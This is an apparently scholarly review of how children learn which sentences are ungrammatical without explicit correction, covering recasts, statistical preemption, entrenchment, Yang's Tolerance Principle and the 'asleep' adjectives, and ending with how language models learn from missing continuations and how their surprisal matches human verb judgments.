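The psychologist Matthew Saxton argues that a recast is more than another example of correct speech. A child who hears "mice" on its own may conclude that English has two words for the same thing. Marcus makes a similar point: a child who hears "I ate the food" can't tell from it whether "eated" is wrong or just another way of saying "ate". According to Saxton's contrast theory, a recast is different because it comes right after the child's error. The child says "mouses", and the adult immediately says "mice" about the same animals. Hearing the two forms together, the child can see that they compete and that the adult chose "mice".

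Saxton tested this in 1997 with 36 children, about five years old on average, and six made-up verbs with irregular past tenses, such as "pell" (past tense "pold"). For some verbs, the children heard the correct past tense before they could make an error. For others, they made an error first and the experimenter replied with the correct form. The children used the correct form more often, and repeated fewer errors, when they heard it in reply to their own mistake. Every child took part in both conditions, so differences between children can't account for the result. However, the study measured immediate effects, and the children knew they were there to learn new words.

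In *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*, Chouinard and Clark (2003) followed the everyday conversations of five children between the ages of two and four, three learning English and two learning French. Adults reformulated the children's faulty sentences significantly more often than they repeated correct ones. "Reformulation" is Chouinard and Clark's term for roughly what this report calls a recast. Adults reformulated errors of pronunciation, word form, vocabulary and syntax at similar rates, which counts against Marcus's claim that feedback is patchy, although the sample is small. Chouinard and Clark argue that a child can recognise the correction because the adult evidently means the same thing but says it differently, and the difference shows the child where the error was.

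Children seem to check whether the adult has understood them. At two years and five months, a boy called Abe said "the plant didn't cried". His father asked "the plant cried?" and Abe said no. The father tried again with "the plant didn't cry", and Abe agreed. This is good evidence that Abe was listening closely to the reply, but weaker evidence that he noticed the change from "cried" to "cry", since he would have had the same reason to agree if his father had repeated "the plant didn't cried".

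Even blunt correction can fail to fix the intended error. In an exchange David McNeill recorded in the 1960s, a child said "Nobody don't like me", and the mother told the child to say "nobody likes me". After several rounds of this, the child said "Oh! Nobody don't likes me", adding the "s" but keeping the double negative.

Waller and colleagues tested whether Saxton's result would hold when children were focused on something else. In their first experiment, three- and four-year-olds played a game over video in which they helped to repair a "dream machine" by counting and naming pictures. One group named the pictures before hearing the experimenter say the correct plural, so their errors received a recast. The other group heard the correct plural before speaking, and both groups heard it the same number of times. Before the game, the children got about 65% of the irregular plurals wrong.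 Only the group that heard the plural first made reliably fewer errors afterwards.

However, a direct comparison of how much the two groups improved found no significant difference, so the experiment shows neither an advantage nor a disadvantage for recasts. Counting may also have taken up most of the children's attention. In a second experiment without the counting, the same children received recasts for some words and heard the plural first for others. They improved on both, and recasts again gave no advantage. Waller and colleagues suggest that saying "mouses" strengthens the habit of saying it, and that a recast at best offsets this. That would also explain why the results differ from Saxton's with made-up verbs, where the children had no old habit to overcome, but neither experiment tests it directly.

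All these experiments measure what children do within a single session. For longer periods, the most thorough evidence comes from Morgan and colleagues, who examined more than 9,000 uses of nouns by Adam and two girls, Eve and Sarah. If recasts work as corrections, a child should be more likely to include the article after hearing one. Adam's next noun had an article 23% of the time after a recast and 34% of the time when the adult had carried on. Eve's figures were 29% and 37%. Recasts looked no more effective when the researchers counted only later uses of the same noun, or only the period when the children already used articles at least half the time.

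Over months, the total number of recasts the children had heard and the total number of articles they had used both rose, and the two totals were strongly correlated. Morgan and colleagues point out that the number of animal crackers the children had eaten would show the same correlation. They therefore borrowed a method that economists use to test whether interest rates help to predict employment. The method first removes the steady upward trend. It then predicts a child's use of articles from the child's earlier use, and checks whether adding the earlier rate of recasts improves the prediction. With gaps of two to twelve weeks, recasts did help to predict the children's grammar, but more recasts were followed by less correct speech. Morgan and colleagues found the same pattern for a second common error, the missing or misplaced auxiliary in questions like "What that can do?"

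We can't safely conclude that recasts do harm, because there were only three children and parents may recast more when a child is having trouble, for reasons that earlier article use doesn't fully capture. But if recasts were a major cause of improvement, we would expect to see it with missing articles, because adults recast them so often. Morgan and colleagues also suggest that a child might not take recasts as corrections, because adults rephrase correct sentences too. A child who says "He turned the light on" may hear "Yes, he turned on the light", and a child who treated every such reply as a correction would stop using many correct sentences.

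A study by Michael Farrar, which Morgan and colleagues also discuss, offers evidence for both camps. Its 23-month-olds were two to three times as likely to copy a grammatical ending or small word from a recast as from other replies, but they were also three times as likely to repeat their original error after a recast. Recasts seem to make a child say the sentence again, sometimes with the correction and sometimes with the error. In the recordings studied by Waller and colleagues, children repeated the error after a recast about twice as often as they used the corrected form.

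### Children who get little correction

Most of the families in these studies spoke English at home, and many of the parents were well educated. In the 1980s the anthropologists Elinor Ochs and Bambi Schieffelin described how adults talk to small children in communities in Samoa and among the Kaluli of Papua New Guinea. American mothers often guess what a toddler is trying to say and then say it in full. Adults in these communities seldom did this, and the children still learned Samoan and Kaluli. This is important evidence for Marcus's argument, because such replies can't be necessary if many children learn to talk without them.

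One reply is that these adults give other kinds of feedback. Samoan adults who can't understand a child tend to have the child repeat what they said, which resembles the clarification questions that Demetras and colleagues counted. Kaluli adults tell children what to say and correct their wording. The descriptions of these communities also weren't designed to measure how often adults respond differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, so they can't rule out a difference in frequency like those found in American homes. The evidence therefore suggests that children don't need recasts, but it shows much less clearly that they can learn without any reaction from adults.

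A child who cannot speak gives a cleaner test, because nobody can correct errors the child never makes. Karin Stromswold studied one such boy and found that he had learned grammatical rules. This single case is enough to show that a person can learn a good deal of grammar without correction. Adults also reject uncommon verbs in sentences like "The funny clown chuckled Lisa", which is further evidence of learning without correction.

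The evidence makes it unlikely that correction generally keeps children from overgeneralising. It is more plausible that correction speeds up learning, especially for a form like "mice", where the adult's reply contains everything the child needs to learn. A recast of "I said her no" gives the child the right sentence but doesn't show which other verbs behave like "say".

### Learning what a word does not mean

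Parents' open corrections mostly concern what a child says about the world, and children may be better able to use these than corrections of their grammar. A child who calls a cat a dog and hears "no, that's not a dog" learns something about the meaning of "dog". Research on word learning has largely assumed that children rely on positive examples. *20-month-olds can use negative evidence while learning word meanings* (de Carvalho and Dautriche, 2025) tested whether children can also use negative examples. Its two experiments, with 73 English-learning children in all, used sentences such as "This is not a danu", where "danu" was a word new to the children. The 20-month-olds used these sentences to narrow down what the word could mean.

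Here the adult volunteers the information, whereas a recast responds to something the child has said. The child also has much less to work out, because the sentence says explicitly what the object is not. The experiments show that children can take account of "not" before they are two, since a learner that noticed only that "danu" was said near the object would have drawn the opposite conclusion. They don't show how often parents say such things at home, or how much of a child's vocabulary depends on them.

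## What children infer from sentences they never hear

Even when no one corrects them, children hear people use "donate" with "to" and never with a double object. How much they should infer from this depends on how often the double object would likely have come up if English allowed it.

### How much an absence is worth

Suppose a child is choosing between the narrow grammar N, in which "donate" takes only the pattern with "to", and the wide grammar W, in which it takes both patterns and speakers use them equally often. The child hears the verb ten times, always with "to". This is certain under N but has a probability of 0.5^10, or 1 in 1,024, under W. The ten sentences are therefore 1,024 times as likely under N as under W. Even a child who started with the belief that W was 19 times as likely as N, perhaps because most verbs it knows take both patterns, should now consider N about 54 times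 as likely as W.

The evidence is much weaker if speakers of W would use the double object only 5% of the time. Ten uses with "to" then have a probability of 0.95^10, or about 0.6, under W, and they favour N by only about 1.7 to 1. The child would have to hear the verb about 135 times to reach the odds that ten uses gave before. In general, if W gives the missing pattern a share q of the verb's uses, then n uses without it favour N by a factor of

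1 / (1 − q)^n.

A child doesn't know q in advance. If it considered every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, ten uses would give it odds of 11 to 1, but it could estimate q better by looking at other verbs. Perek and Goldberg (2017) describe an experiment by Elizabeth Wonnacott and colleagues in which adults learned an invented language with two patterns that meant the same thing. When each of the 12 verbs appeared in only one pattern, the adults tended to keep it there. When some verbs appeared in both, the adults were more willing to use the others in the pattern they hadn't heard them in. They seem to have inferred from the whole language how strongly a verb's absence from a pattern suggested that it couldn't be used there.

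The calculation assumes that N forbids the double object absolutely, so a single slip by an adult would refute N. In a more realistic version of N, speakers would make the mistake in, say, one of every thousand uses. With q at one half, ten ordinary uses still favour N by about 1,000 to 1, but one slip reduces the odds to about 2 to 1. The child would need to hear about nine more ordinary uses to make up for the slip, or nearly eighty if q were 5%.

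Nobody hears rare verbs often enough for this to work verb by verb, but a child could treat similar verbs as a class. If the child hears ten Latinate verbs ten times each, with q at 5%, the hundred sentences together favour a ban on the whole class by about 170 to 1, while the ten sentences for each verb favour a ban by only 1.7 to 1. The child then has to decide which verbs belong together, the same difficulty it would face in learning from recasts of missing articles.

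### When an absence means nothing

These calculations assume that the child hears a sample of what people would actually say. A language course could instead show random combinations of words and mark each one right or wrong. The chance that it hadn't yet shown "donate" with a double object would then be the same under N and W, because the course would choose combinations without regard to whether they were right.

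Hsu and Griffiths built two computer models that differ in this assumption and trained them on an invented language of three-word sentences. The language had four verbs and three word orders, A, B and C. One verb was correct in both A and B, one only in A and one only in B. Order C was always wrong. The fourth verb appeared 18 times in A as a correct sentence and six times in C as an error, but never in B.

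The generative model estimated how often speakers use each verb in each order, and it learned from all the verbs together how strongly a verb tends to keep to one order. It predicted that the fourth verb was incorrect in B. The discriminative model learned only to sort sentences into correct and incorrect. It had no examples of the fourth verb in B, so it relied on what it had learned about the verb and the order separately. Order B had been correct in 27 of 30 examples and the verb in 18 of 24, so the model classified the combination as correct. Hsu and Griffiths connect discriminative learners with Gold's theorem, which also makes no assumption about how often each sentence occurs.

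They then taught the language to 22 people, who all saw the same 96 sentences and got the same information about which were correct. One group heard the correct sentences from an adult who never made mistakes and the incorrect ones from a child who always did. The other group judged each sentence and then learned whether the judgment was right. The first group overwhelmingly rejected the fourth verb in order B, while most of the second group accepted it.

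The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007), but the design allows another explanation. For the two verbs that took only one order, Hsu and Griffiths divided the errors evenly between the two wrong orders. The fourth verb's errors were all in C, as were those of the verb that took both A and B. Anyone who studied the errors closely therefore had a positive reason to accept the fourth verb in B. People in the first group said afterwards that they had ignored the child's sentences, whereas the second group had to attend to errors to do the task.

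The first group did worse, however, on the verb that took both orders. They accepted it in each order only about 70% of the time, because many of them assumed that a verb has just one order, while the second group always accepted it. Hsu and Griffiths think that real children are more like the first group, since they learn by listening to people talk. That seems right, although an experiment with 22 adults and four verbs can show only that people are able to learn this way.

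Most people in the second group judged the fourth verb correct in order B, but only 20% of the sentences they produced with that verb used that order. People may avoid a form because they haven't heard it, without thinking it is wrong. If a child never says "the asleep cat", we can't infer that the child has learned a rule against it.

### Which uses of a verb count

So far, n has stood for all the times a child hears a verb, but they may not all be relevant. Most English speakers dislike "the magician disappeared the rabbit". One explanation, called entrenchment, is that each use of "disappear" in any other pattern makes speakers a little more reluctant to use it in a new one. Under another, called preemption, the only uses that matter are those in which a speaker might have said "disappeared the rabbit" but chose another phrase with the same meaning, normally "made the rabbit disappear".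 "The rabbit disappeared into the bushes" is then irrelevant, because nobody is making the rabbit disappear.

Entrenchment and preemption make different predictions about "the lifeguard swam the children to shore". "Swim" is a common verb that hardly ever takes an object of this kind, so if entrenchment were the whole explanation, the sentence should sound bad. But English has no standard alternative phrase for the same event, so preemption gives no reason to reject it. People do say such things. *Learning What NOT to Say* (Boyd and Goldberg, 2011) quotes "The python coughed her back out" and "snoring his head off", both with verbs that speakers normally use without an object.

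The linguist Anatol Stefanowitsch has proposed a more precise form of entrenchment, which resembles Clark and Lappin's reasoning about "he am hungry". In a corpus containing 136,551 verbs, "say" occurs 3,333 times and the double-object pattern 1,824 times. If verbs and patterns combined freely, "say" should take a double object about

1,824 × 3,333 / 136,551 ≈ 44.5

times. It never does, so a learner could conclude that "Dad said Sue something nice" is wrong. Boyd and Goldberg object that the same method would rule out the coughing python, since the verb and the pattern are both common enough for their absence together to stand out. It would also fail to rule out a rare verb in a rare pattern, because the expected number there is close to zero anyway.

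Goldberg (2011), in *Corpus evidence of the viability of statistical preemption*, defines preemption using a conditional probability. A verb is preempted from pattern A if speakers are very likely to use pattern B in contexts that would have suited A. In the earlier formula, n then counts only those contexts. There are fewer of them, but each is stronger evidence because q is much higher in them than across all uses of the verb.

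Two patterns are almost never exact synonyms, so it can be hard to tell when a context suits both. An adult may choose one just to stress a particular word, as in "You gave your sandwich to the dog!?" So hearing "she explained the story to him" once is very weak evidence against "explained him the story". The learner has to hear the version with "to" repeatedly in situations where the double object would have been at least as natural. Boyd and Goldberg regard a recast as a special case of preemption, in which the child has just said the form it would have expected to hear.

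*A-adjectives, statistical preemption, and the evidence* (Goldberg and Boyd, 2015) describes preemption as ordinary learning from mistaken predictions. The listener expects one form, hears another, and expects the first a little less next time. To learn this way, toddlers would only need to predict what others are about to say, not multiply probabilities. Much experimental work on listening suggests that people do make such predictions.

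### Telling preemption and entrenchment apart

In 1999, Patricia Brooks and Michael Tomasello tested children aged six and seven with invented verbs. Some heard a verb only in sentences like "The cow is chamming". Others also heard "Ernie's making the cow cham". When an experimenter asked what Ernie did to the cow, the children who had heard both were less than half as likely as the others to answer "Ernie chammed the cow". Already having a way to express the meaning apparently made them less willing to create a new one.

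Robenalt and Goldberg (2015) tested adults on real verbs in *Judgment evidence for statistical preemption*. They chose pairs of verbs with similar meanings, one common and one rare, such as "disappear" and "vanish" or "swim" and "backstroke". They put the verbs into unusual sentences and asked people to rephrase any they thought they could improve. Eighteen of twenty people changed "the magician disappeared the rabbit" to a version with "made the rabbit disappear". There was no such agreement about "the lifeguard swam the children to shore".

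Another 108 people then rated the sentences on a five-point scale. When a sentence had an agreed alternative, people rated it 0.45 points higher with the rare verb than with the common one, adjusted for their ratings of the same verbs in ordinary sentences. So "vanished the rabbit" is somewhat better than "disappeared the rabbit". When a sentence had no agreed alternative, the verb's frequency made no difference. If entrenchment were the main influence, the common verb should have sounded worse in both cases. A second experiment, using only one grammatical pattern, gave the same result.

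These experiments are good evidence for preemption, but the effect isn't large. When Robenalt and Goldberg left the ordinary sentences out of the first analysis, the effect shrank to 0.28 points and was only marginally significant. They also assumed, without counting, that common verbs occur more often in their competing phrases than rare verbs do. This is true of at least one pair, since Boyd and Goldberg found "make something disappear" ten times as often as "make something vanish" in a large corpus of American English.

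People also preferred the unusual sentences that had no agreed alternative to those that had one, but this comparison is less reliable. People don't rephrase a sentence they already like, so the sorting tends to put the better sentences in the group without alternatives.

Other researchers have compared people's ratings of many real verbs with how often those verbs occur in corpora, with conflicting results. *Preemption versus Entrenchment* (2015) found an effect of entrenchment in adults and in children aged nine and ten, but none of preemption. Robenalt and Goldberg report that the 2014 study of dative errors by Ambridge, Pine, Rowland and colleagues did find an effect of preemption, and that entrenchment explained nothing more once preemption was in the analysis.

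Ambridge, Barak and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Both Preemption and Entrenchment in the Retreat from Verb Overgeneralization*, reanalysed the data from five earlier papers. Preemption and entrenchment each nearly always predicted the ratings when used alone, but the two measures were so closely correlated that their effects could rarely be separated. A verb that is common overall is usually also common in the competing phrase. *The crosslinguistic acquisition of sentence structure* had the same problem with speakers of English, Japanese, Hindi and Hebrew.

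The prefix "un-" makes it easier to separate entrenchment from preemption. People might reject "unsqueeze" because they often hear "squeeze" (entrenchment) or because they would say "release" instead (preemption). "Squeeze" and "release" are different words, so their frequencies are less closely connected. Here Ambridge and colleagues found a separate effect of each. When they combined the results of all the studies, both effects were reliable, and preemption seemed to grow stronger with age. This makes sense if children need a lot of experience before they know which phrases compete.

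An invented language allows an even cleaner separation, because the experimenter controls what each form means and how often it occurs. In *Statistical learning of restricted generalizations in an artificial language*, Samara, Wonnacott and Ambridge taught 80 adults sentences made of a verb and one of two particles, "gos" and "kem". Everyone heard "chila gos" 64 times and never heard "chila kem". They also heard a second verb 64 times with only "kem", and a third 32 times with each particle, so they knew that a verb could take both.

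The two groups heard the same words but learned different meanings for "kem". In the preemption group, both particles went with scenes in which someone acted on an object, roughly "he dropped the ball" and "he made the ball drop". In the entrenchment group, "kem" went with scenes in which the object moved by itself, as in "the ball dropped". So "chila kem" would have fit every scene described with "chila gos" in the preemption group, but none in the entrenchment group. Participants then rated "chila kem" and a similar sentence with a verb they had never heard. If the 64 uses had taught them that "chila kem" was wrong, they should have rated it lower than the sentence with the new verb.

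The preemption group did so, and the entrenchment group did not. Samara and colleagues report the results as Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. The factor in favour of an effect was about 139 for preemption and 0.09 for entrenchment, so the entrenchment data favoured no effect by about 11 to 1. Samara and colleagues (2023) went on to report five studies of this kind, with adults and children, in *Learners restrict their linguistic generalizations using preemption but not entrenchment*. All five found an effect of preemption. None found an effect of entrenchment, and three gave positive evidence that it had none.

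This result is expected from the calculation with n and q, since people in the entrenchment group had never seen an occasion on which anyone would have said "chila kem". It is harder to reconcile with the results for "un-". The reason may be that people in these experiments watched an animation with each sentence and so knew what it meant, whereas children often have to guess. If children sometimes mistake an ordinary use of a verb for an occasion for the missing form, then all uses of the verb will have some effect, and the result will look like entrenchment. Ambridge and colleagues similarly suspect that both effects are by-products of learning to express meanings rather than separate mechanisms.

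The meaning of the verb matters too. "The joke giggled him" is odd partly because giggling comes from inside a person, while the sentence pattern suggests someone acting directly on someone else. In *The crosslinguistic acquisition of sentence structure*, people's ratings depended on how easily the cause and the result merge into a single event. Breaking a truck is more like a single event than making a man laugh is. A learner who noticed this could avoid some errors with verbs it had hardly ever heard. But meaning doesn't explain everything, because "the magician banished the woman" is fine and "the magician vanished the woman" is not.

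Adults who learn a second language seem to make less use of preemption. *Reduced Competition Effects and Noisier Representations in a Second Language* (Tachihara and Goldberg, 2019) reports five studies in which second-language speakers accepted unusual but understandable sentences more readily than native speakers did, and were somewhat less likely to offer the conventional alternative. Reading the alternative just beforehand made no difference to the second-language speakers. More recent evidence suggests that repetition can help. Language learners who saw conventional sentences many times, with no instruction or feedback, later rated the corresponding unconventional sentences lower than unrelated ones. The effect was clearest in intermediate learners. If preemption depends on predicting the usual phrase, it should be weak in people who don't yet know the language well enough to do so.

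### "The asleep cat"

The longest argument about whether children can learn this way concerns adjectives like "asleep", "afraid", "alive" and "afloat", which English speakers avoid putting before a noun. Meaning and sound don't explain this, because "the sleeping cat" and "the aloof cat" are both fine.

Boyd and Goldberg showed Princeton students pairs of animals with labels underneath. One animal moved towards a star, and the student had to say which. If its label was "ablim", the student could say either "the ablim pig" or "the pig that's ablim". "Ablim" was invented to look like "asleep", and other labels, such as "chammy", were invented words that didn't. Beforehand, the students watched the experimenter describe a few scenes, which differed between three experiments with about 20 students in each. The table gives the percentage of answers with the adjective before the noun.

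| What students heard beforehand | Invented words like "ablim" | Invented words like "chammy" | Real words like "asleep" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No words like "ablim" | 62% | 88% | 20% |
| "The pig that was ablim" | 24% | 94% | 14% |
| "The hamster that's ablim and proud of himself" | 89% | 99% | 31% |

Six sentences with two of the invented words lowered the figure from 62% to 24%. The students avoided two other "ablim"-like words just as much, although they had not heard them beforehand. Sentences with "proud of himself" had no such effect. English doesn't allow "the proud of himself hamster", so the experimenter had to use a relative clause whatever kind of word "ablim" was. The sentence is therefore equally probable whether or not "ablim" can come before a noun, so it shouldn't count as evidence either way. If any use after a noun counted, as entrenchment implies, both kinds of sentence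 should have lowered the figure.

Boyd and Goldberg don't think this reasoning is too sophisticated for children. They cite an experiment in which 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a light with her head. Most infants later copied her if her hands had been free, but used their hands if she had been holding a blanket around herself, as though they understood that she had had no choice.

Yang questions whether the students learned anything about English from the six sentences. As native speakers, they already knew how words like "asleep" behave, and seeing "ablim" in a relative clause may only have helped them recognise it as one of these words. They may also have copied the sentence pattern they had just heard. Goldberg and Boyd answered the copying explanation convincingly. The students heard equally many relative clauses in all three experiments, and copying a particular word's pattern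 doesn't usually last as long as it would have needed to here. The two sides largely agree about the students' prior knowledge, because Boyd and Goldberg also think the students learned so fast because they already had the category. The experiment therefore can't show how children acquire that category.

Yang found that only 65 of about 180,000 sentences that adults had said to children contained an adjective in a relative clause, as in "do you have anything that is sharp?" These contained 46 different adjectives, so a child would seldom hear the same one twice in a relative clause. Suppose a learner decides that an adjective can't come before a noun if it has heard the adjective in a relative clause but never before a noun. It would rule out 18 of the 46. Only six of these really sound odd before a noun, and the other 12 include "careful", "annoying" and "jolly". In a larger collection of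 4.3 million words, at least seven of those 12 still never came before a noun.

The same learner would miss at least nine of the twelve adjectives like "asleep" in the smaller collection, because no adult used them in a relative clause. It would also be wrong about "green", which adults put before nouns thousands of times but never used in a relative clause. Yang argues that preemption should therefore make "the frog that is green" ungrammatical.

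Goldberg and Boyd replied that Yang had counted the wrong sentences. A sentence such as "the boy is afraid" can be evidence against using "afraid" before a noun, provided that "the afraid boy" would have suited the situation. Many other sentences are not evidence. Children often hear "be careful", but no parent would say "be a careful child" instead, so it isn't evidence against using "careful" before a noun. Similarly, when adults say "the green frog", they usually have no reason to prefer "the frog that is green". A child can also see that "green" belongs with other colour words, which appear in both positions.

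This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the theory much harder to test, because no simple search can identify when a speaker might have put the adjective first. Goldberg and Boyd also argue that children's experience of "careful" is unlikely to be preemptive because "careful" can come before a noun, but this argument assumes the result the theory is supposed to explain.

### Yang's rule for exceptions

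Yang proposes instead that children extend the restriction from phrases about place to words like "asleep", which requires them to notice that the two are alike. English speakers use words like "right", "straight" and "wide" with phrases about place, as in "the cat ran straight out of the house", but not with most adjectives, so "the car is right new" sounds wrong. They also use them with some words like "asleep", as in "wide awake" and "go right ahead". In the 4.3 million words, Yang found eight of the twelve words in question used this way. The child still has to decide whether eight out of twelve is enough to extend the pattern to the other four.

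For this Yang uses a general rule called the Tolerance Principle. If a pattern could apply to N words, learners treat it as productive, and extend it to new words, only if the number of exceptions is no greater than

N / ln N,

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 100 words the limit is about 21.7, so a learner can tolerate at most 21 exceptions. For 12 words the limit is 4.8. The tolerated share falls from about 40% of 12 words to 15% of 800, so a learner with a small vocabulary can form a rule on relatively thin evidence.

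The formula comes from comparing how long a speaker would take to find a word with and without a rule. Suppose the speaker keeps all N words in a list, most frequent first, and searches from the top. If the second word is about half as frequent as the first, the third about a third as frequent, and so on, the average search takes about N/ln N steps. Now suppose the speaker stores a rule and a list of exceptions, and has to check every exception before applying the rule. The rule saves time only if there are fewer than about N/ln N exceptions.

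English has about 120 irregular verbs, so by this formula a learner needs to know about 800 verbs before treating "-ed" as the regular past tense. French adjectives usually follow the noun, but in speech to children Yang found 20 that come before it and at least 120 that come after. The formula allows 28 exceptions among 140 adjectives, so a French child can safely learn that adjectives normally follow the noun. For "asleep", the limit is 4.8 exceptions, so the rule would hold even if all four words without supporting evidence were exceptions. Yang adds that a simple majority of eight out of twelve would lead to the same conclusion, so this case doesn't really test the formula.

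Goldberg and Boyd dispute the list of twelve words but not the formula. They regard "across", "ahead", "apart", "around" and "away" as words for places rather than adjectives. All five are among the eight for which Yang found evidence, so removing them leaves seven words, of which only "asleep", "awake" and "aware" have support. The limit for seven words is 7/ln 7, or about 3.6 exceptions, and the four words without support could all be exceptions. By Yang's own principle, the child would then not be entitled to the generalisation.

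They also searched a 450-million-word corpus of American English and found that adverbs like "right" and "far" hardly ever go with words like "asleep", apart from 1,591 cases of "well aware". Ordinary adjectives often take them, as in "far greater" and "far better". The search covered only "right", "well", "far" and "straight", so it left out "wide awake" and "fast asleep", which children hear. But those phrases are doubtful evidence for Yang's view as well, because "wide" also goes with "open", an ordinary adjective, and nobody says "fast in the box".

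Even if a child did link "asleep" to words for places, they might not learn the right rule, because speakers put some of those words before nouns, as in "the outside world" and "the near future". Goldberg and Boyd conclude that the child would still need some evidence that "asleep" in particular doesn't go before nouns.

The two sides also disagree about when children learn the restriction. Yang searched 1.9 million words of speech by children, who were just under three years old on average. Yang excluded "alive" because adults sometimes put it before a noun too, and found that the other words like "asleep" never came before a noun in about 2,300 uses. Yang concluded that children learn the restriction very early. But the children may have been using these words only in the ways they had heard, like the adults in Hsu and Griffiths's experiment who rarely produced a combination that they considered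 correct.

Goldberg and Boyd cite a 2015 experiment in which Hao gave a version of the animal task to children and teenagers aged 6 to 17. Children under ten put words like "asleep" before the noun about as readily as other adjectives, and only the older ones avoided doing so, as adults do. This is much better evidence than the lack of errors in recordings, because the task gives children a clear opportunity to use the form.

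If the restriction takes ten years to learn, 4.3 million words are only a small part of the evidence. Goldberg and Boyd cite estimates that children hear about 13 million words by the age of four in the least talkative homes and 45 million in the most talkative. At the same pace, a ten-year-old would have heard between about 30 and 110 million. Children could therefore hear much more evidence for preemption than Yang's sample suggests, but these totals don't show that they hear the necessary sentences. Showing that would require a count of how often adults say that a cat "is asleep" in situations where "the asleep cat" would have been just as natural, and Goldberg and Boyd don't give one.

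## What language models learn about ungrammatical sentences

Researchers can count every sentence with "explain" in a language model's training text, delete the ones they think matter, and train an identical network on the rest. This lets them test whether a learner that gets no corrections comes to avoid sentences like "she explained him the story", and which other sentences it needs to learn this. They can't do the same with a child, because nobody can record everything a child hears or raise the same child again without some of it.

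### What one wrong prediction teaches

At each position in a text, the network computes a score zᵢ for every possible next token i. It then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

If the token that actually comes next is y, the surprisal is −ln p_y, which equals ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − z_y. Differentiating this with respect to the scores gives p_y − 1 for the actual token and pᵢ for every other token. Training moves each score in the opposite direction, by a step of size η:

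- the score of the actual token rises by η(1 − p_y);
- the score of every other token falls by η · pᵢ.

When a continuation doesn't appear, training lowers its probability more if the network had given it a high probability than if it had given it a low one. This is close to Marcus's definition of indirect negative evidence, which is the absence of something the learner predicted.

Suppose a network has read "she explained" and the text continues with "the story to him". The table shows one step with η = 1, which is far larger than a real step, and treats all other continuations as a single token.

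| Next word | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 50% | +0.50 | 67.0% |
| that | 25% | −0.25 | 15.8% |
| him | 20% | −0.20 | 13.3% |
| anything else | 5% | −0.05 | 3.9% |

The network is now less likely to continue with "him", as in "she explained him the story". But the step lowered the score of "that" even more, although "that" is grammatical here. Over many sentences, the score of a token that follows these words with frequency qᵢ changes by an average of η(qᵢ − pᵢ) per step. The probability of "that" therefore settles near its true frequency, while the probability of "him" keeps falling because no step raises its score.

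But the score for "him" falls more and more slowly. Once the network gives "him" a probability of one in a million, each further step lowers its score by only a millionth of the learning rate η. The probability never reaches zero, and the network has no separate marker for "ungrammatical", which was Marcus's complaint about the older networks. The training rule also doesn't depend on why a word is in the text, so it raises the probability of a false claim's words even where an article quotes the claim only to deny it.

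In practice, training adjusts the parameters that produce the scores rather than the scores themselves, and the network uses the same parameters in other contexts. Evidence about one verb can therefore affect predictions about others, whether or not it should. For example, a training step on what follows "explained" can change what the network predicts after "described".

The effect of a training sentence also depends on where the error would occur. "She explained the story to him" lowers the probability of "him" after "explained", which is where "She explained him the story" becomes ungrammatical. "Tommy made me laugh" doesn't do the same for "Tommy laughed me", because the error there is "me" after "Tommy laughed", and a network training on "Tommy made me laugh" never predicts a word in that position. The training step instead lowers the probability of "laughed" after "Tommy", which makes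 the grammatical "Tommy laughed" less likely too. An ordinary sentence like "Tommy laughed at me" does lower the probability of "me" after "Tommy laughed", although it doesn't compete with "Tommy laughed me" in meaning. The training rule by itself therefore gives no special role to preemption. If preemption matters to a model, it must be because the parameters have come to link one pattern with the other.

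### Comparing models with people

A long grammatical sentence can be less probable than a short ungrammatical one, as Clark and Lappin pointed out, so researchers usually compare two sentences that differ as little as possible. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) did this in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* with 14 pretrained models without post-training, from the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to the largest LLaMA-2 (70 billion). Their 120 items were 80 verbs in the dative patterns, 20 in causatives like "laughed me", and 20 in locatives like "poured the glass with water". Each verb appeared in five pairs of sentences. For each pair, they subtracted the usual version's surprisal per word from the unusual version's.

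In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the gap between the two dative patterns was 2.41 bits per word for verbs like "donate" and "explain", which speakers use almost entirely in one pattern. Each bit halves the probability, so an eight-word sentence is about 600,000 times less likely in the unusual pattern. For verbs like "give", which take both patterns, the gap was 0.33 bits per word, or a factor of about six over eight words.

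The gaps also matched people's preferences. Robert Hawkins and colleagues had earlier collected 50,000 judgments about which dative pattern people prefer with each of 200 verbs. Across the 80 dative verbs, the gaps in the same LLaMA-2 model correlated at 0.79 with these judgments, compared with 0.61 for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.83 for the largest LLaMA-2. A much simpler model that only counts five-word sequences reached 0.41, so memory for common phrases probably explains part of the result but not most of it.

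Some of the errors are as expected from a learner that treats the absence of a pattern as evidence against it. The models strongly preferred one pattern for "cable" and "telegraph", while people like both about equally. Guo and colleagues suggest that these verbs are old-fashioned and appear more often in one pattern for reasons unrelated to grammar. People can apparently treat "she cabled him the news" as rare but acceptable.

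The paper contains several mistakes that affect how much to trust it. It credits one set of human ratings, and the design of its second experiment, to a 2015 article by Isabell Winkler and colleagues about how attention affects judgments of frequency and duration. Both come from Robenalt and Goldberg, whose five-point rating scale the paper describes as a seven-point one. The paper also reports results for "weakly" preempted causative and locative verbs but lists no such verbs in its materials. These mistakes are a reason to put little weight on its correlation of 0.74 for causative verbs, which uses the miscredited ratings.

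The dative result is more reliable because an independent study supports it. In *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) used the same human judgments for 155 verbs and found a correlation of 0.59 for the smallest GPT-2, close to the 0.61 that Guo and colleagues found. Their own model, trained on only 88 million words, reached 0.50.

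In their second experiment, Guo and colleagues tried to separate preemption from entrenchment by comparing 20 verbs that have a competing form with 20 that don't, matched for overall frequency. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the gap was 2.36 bits per word for verbs with a competing form and 0.91 for those without. If only overall frequency mattered, the two gaps should have been about the same.

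The comparison depends on how the verbs were sorted. A verb counted as having a competing form if one alternative pattern made up at least 60% of its relevant uses. It counted as having none if no pattern made up more than 45%, or if no other pattern had the same meaning. This second group includes two kinds of verb. The informative ones are those like "swim", which hardly ever appears in sentences like "swam the children to shore" but has no standard substitute there. The others are spread over several patterns, and they should have a small gap on almost any theory because the model has often seen them in more than one pattern. Including them makes the difference of 1.45 bits weaker evidence for preemption than it looks.

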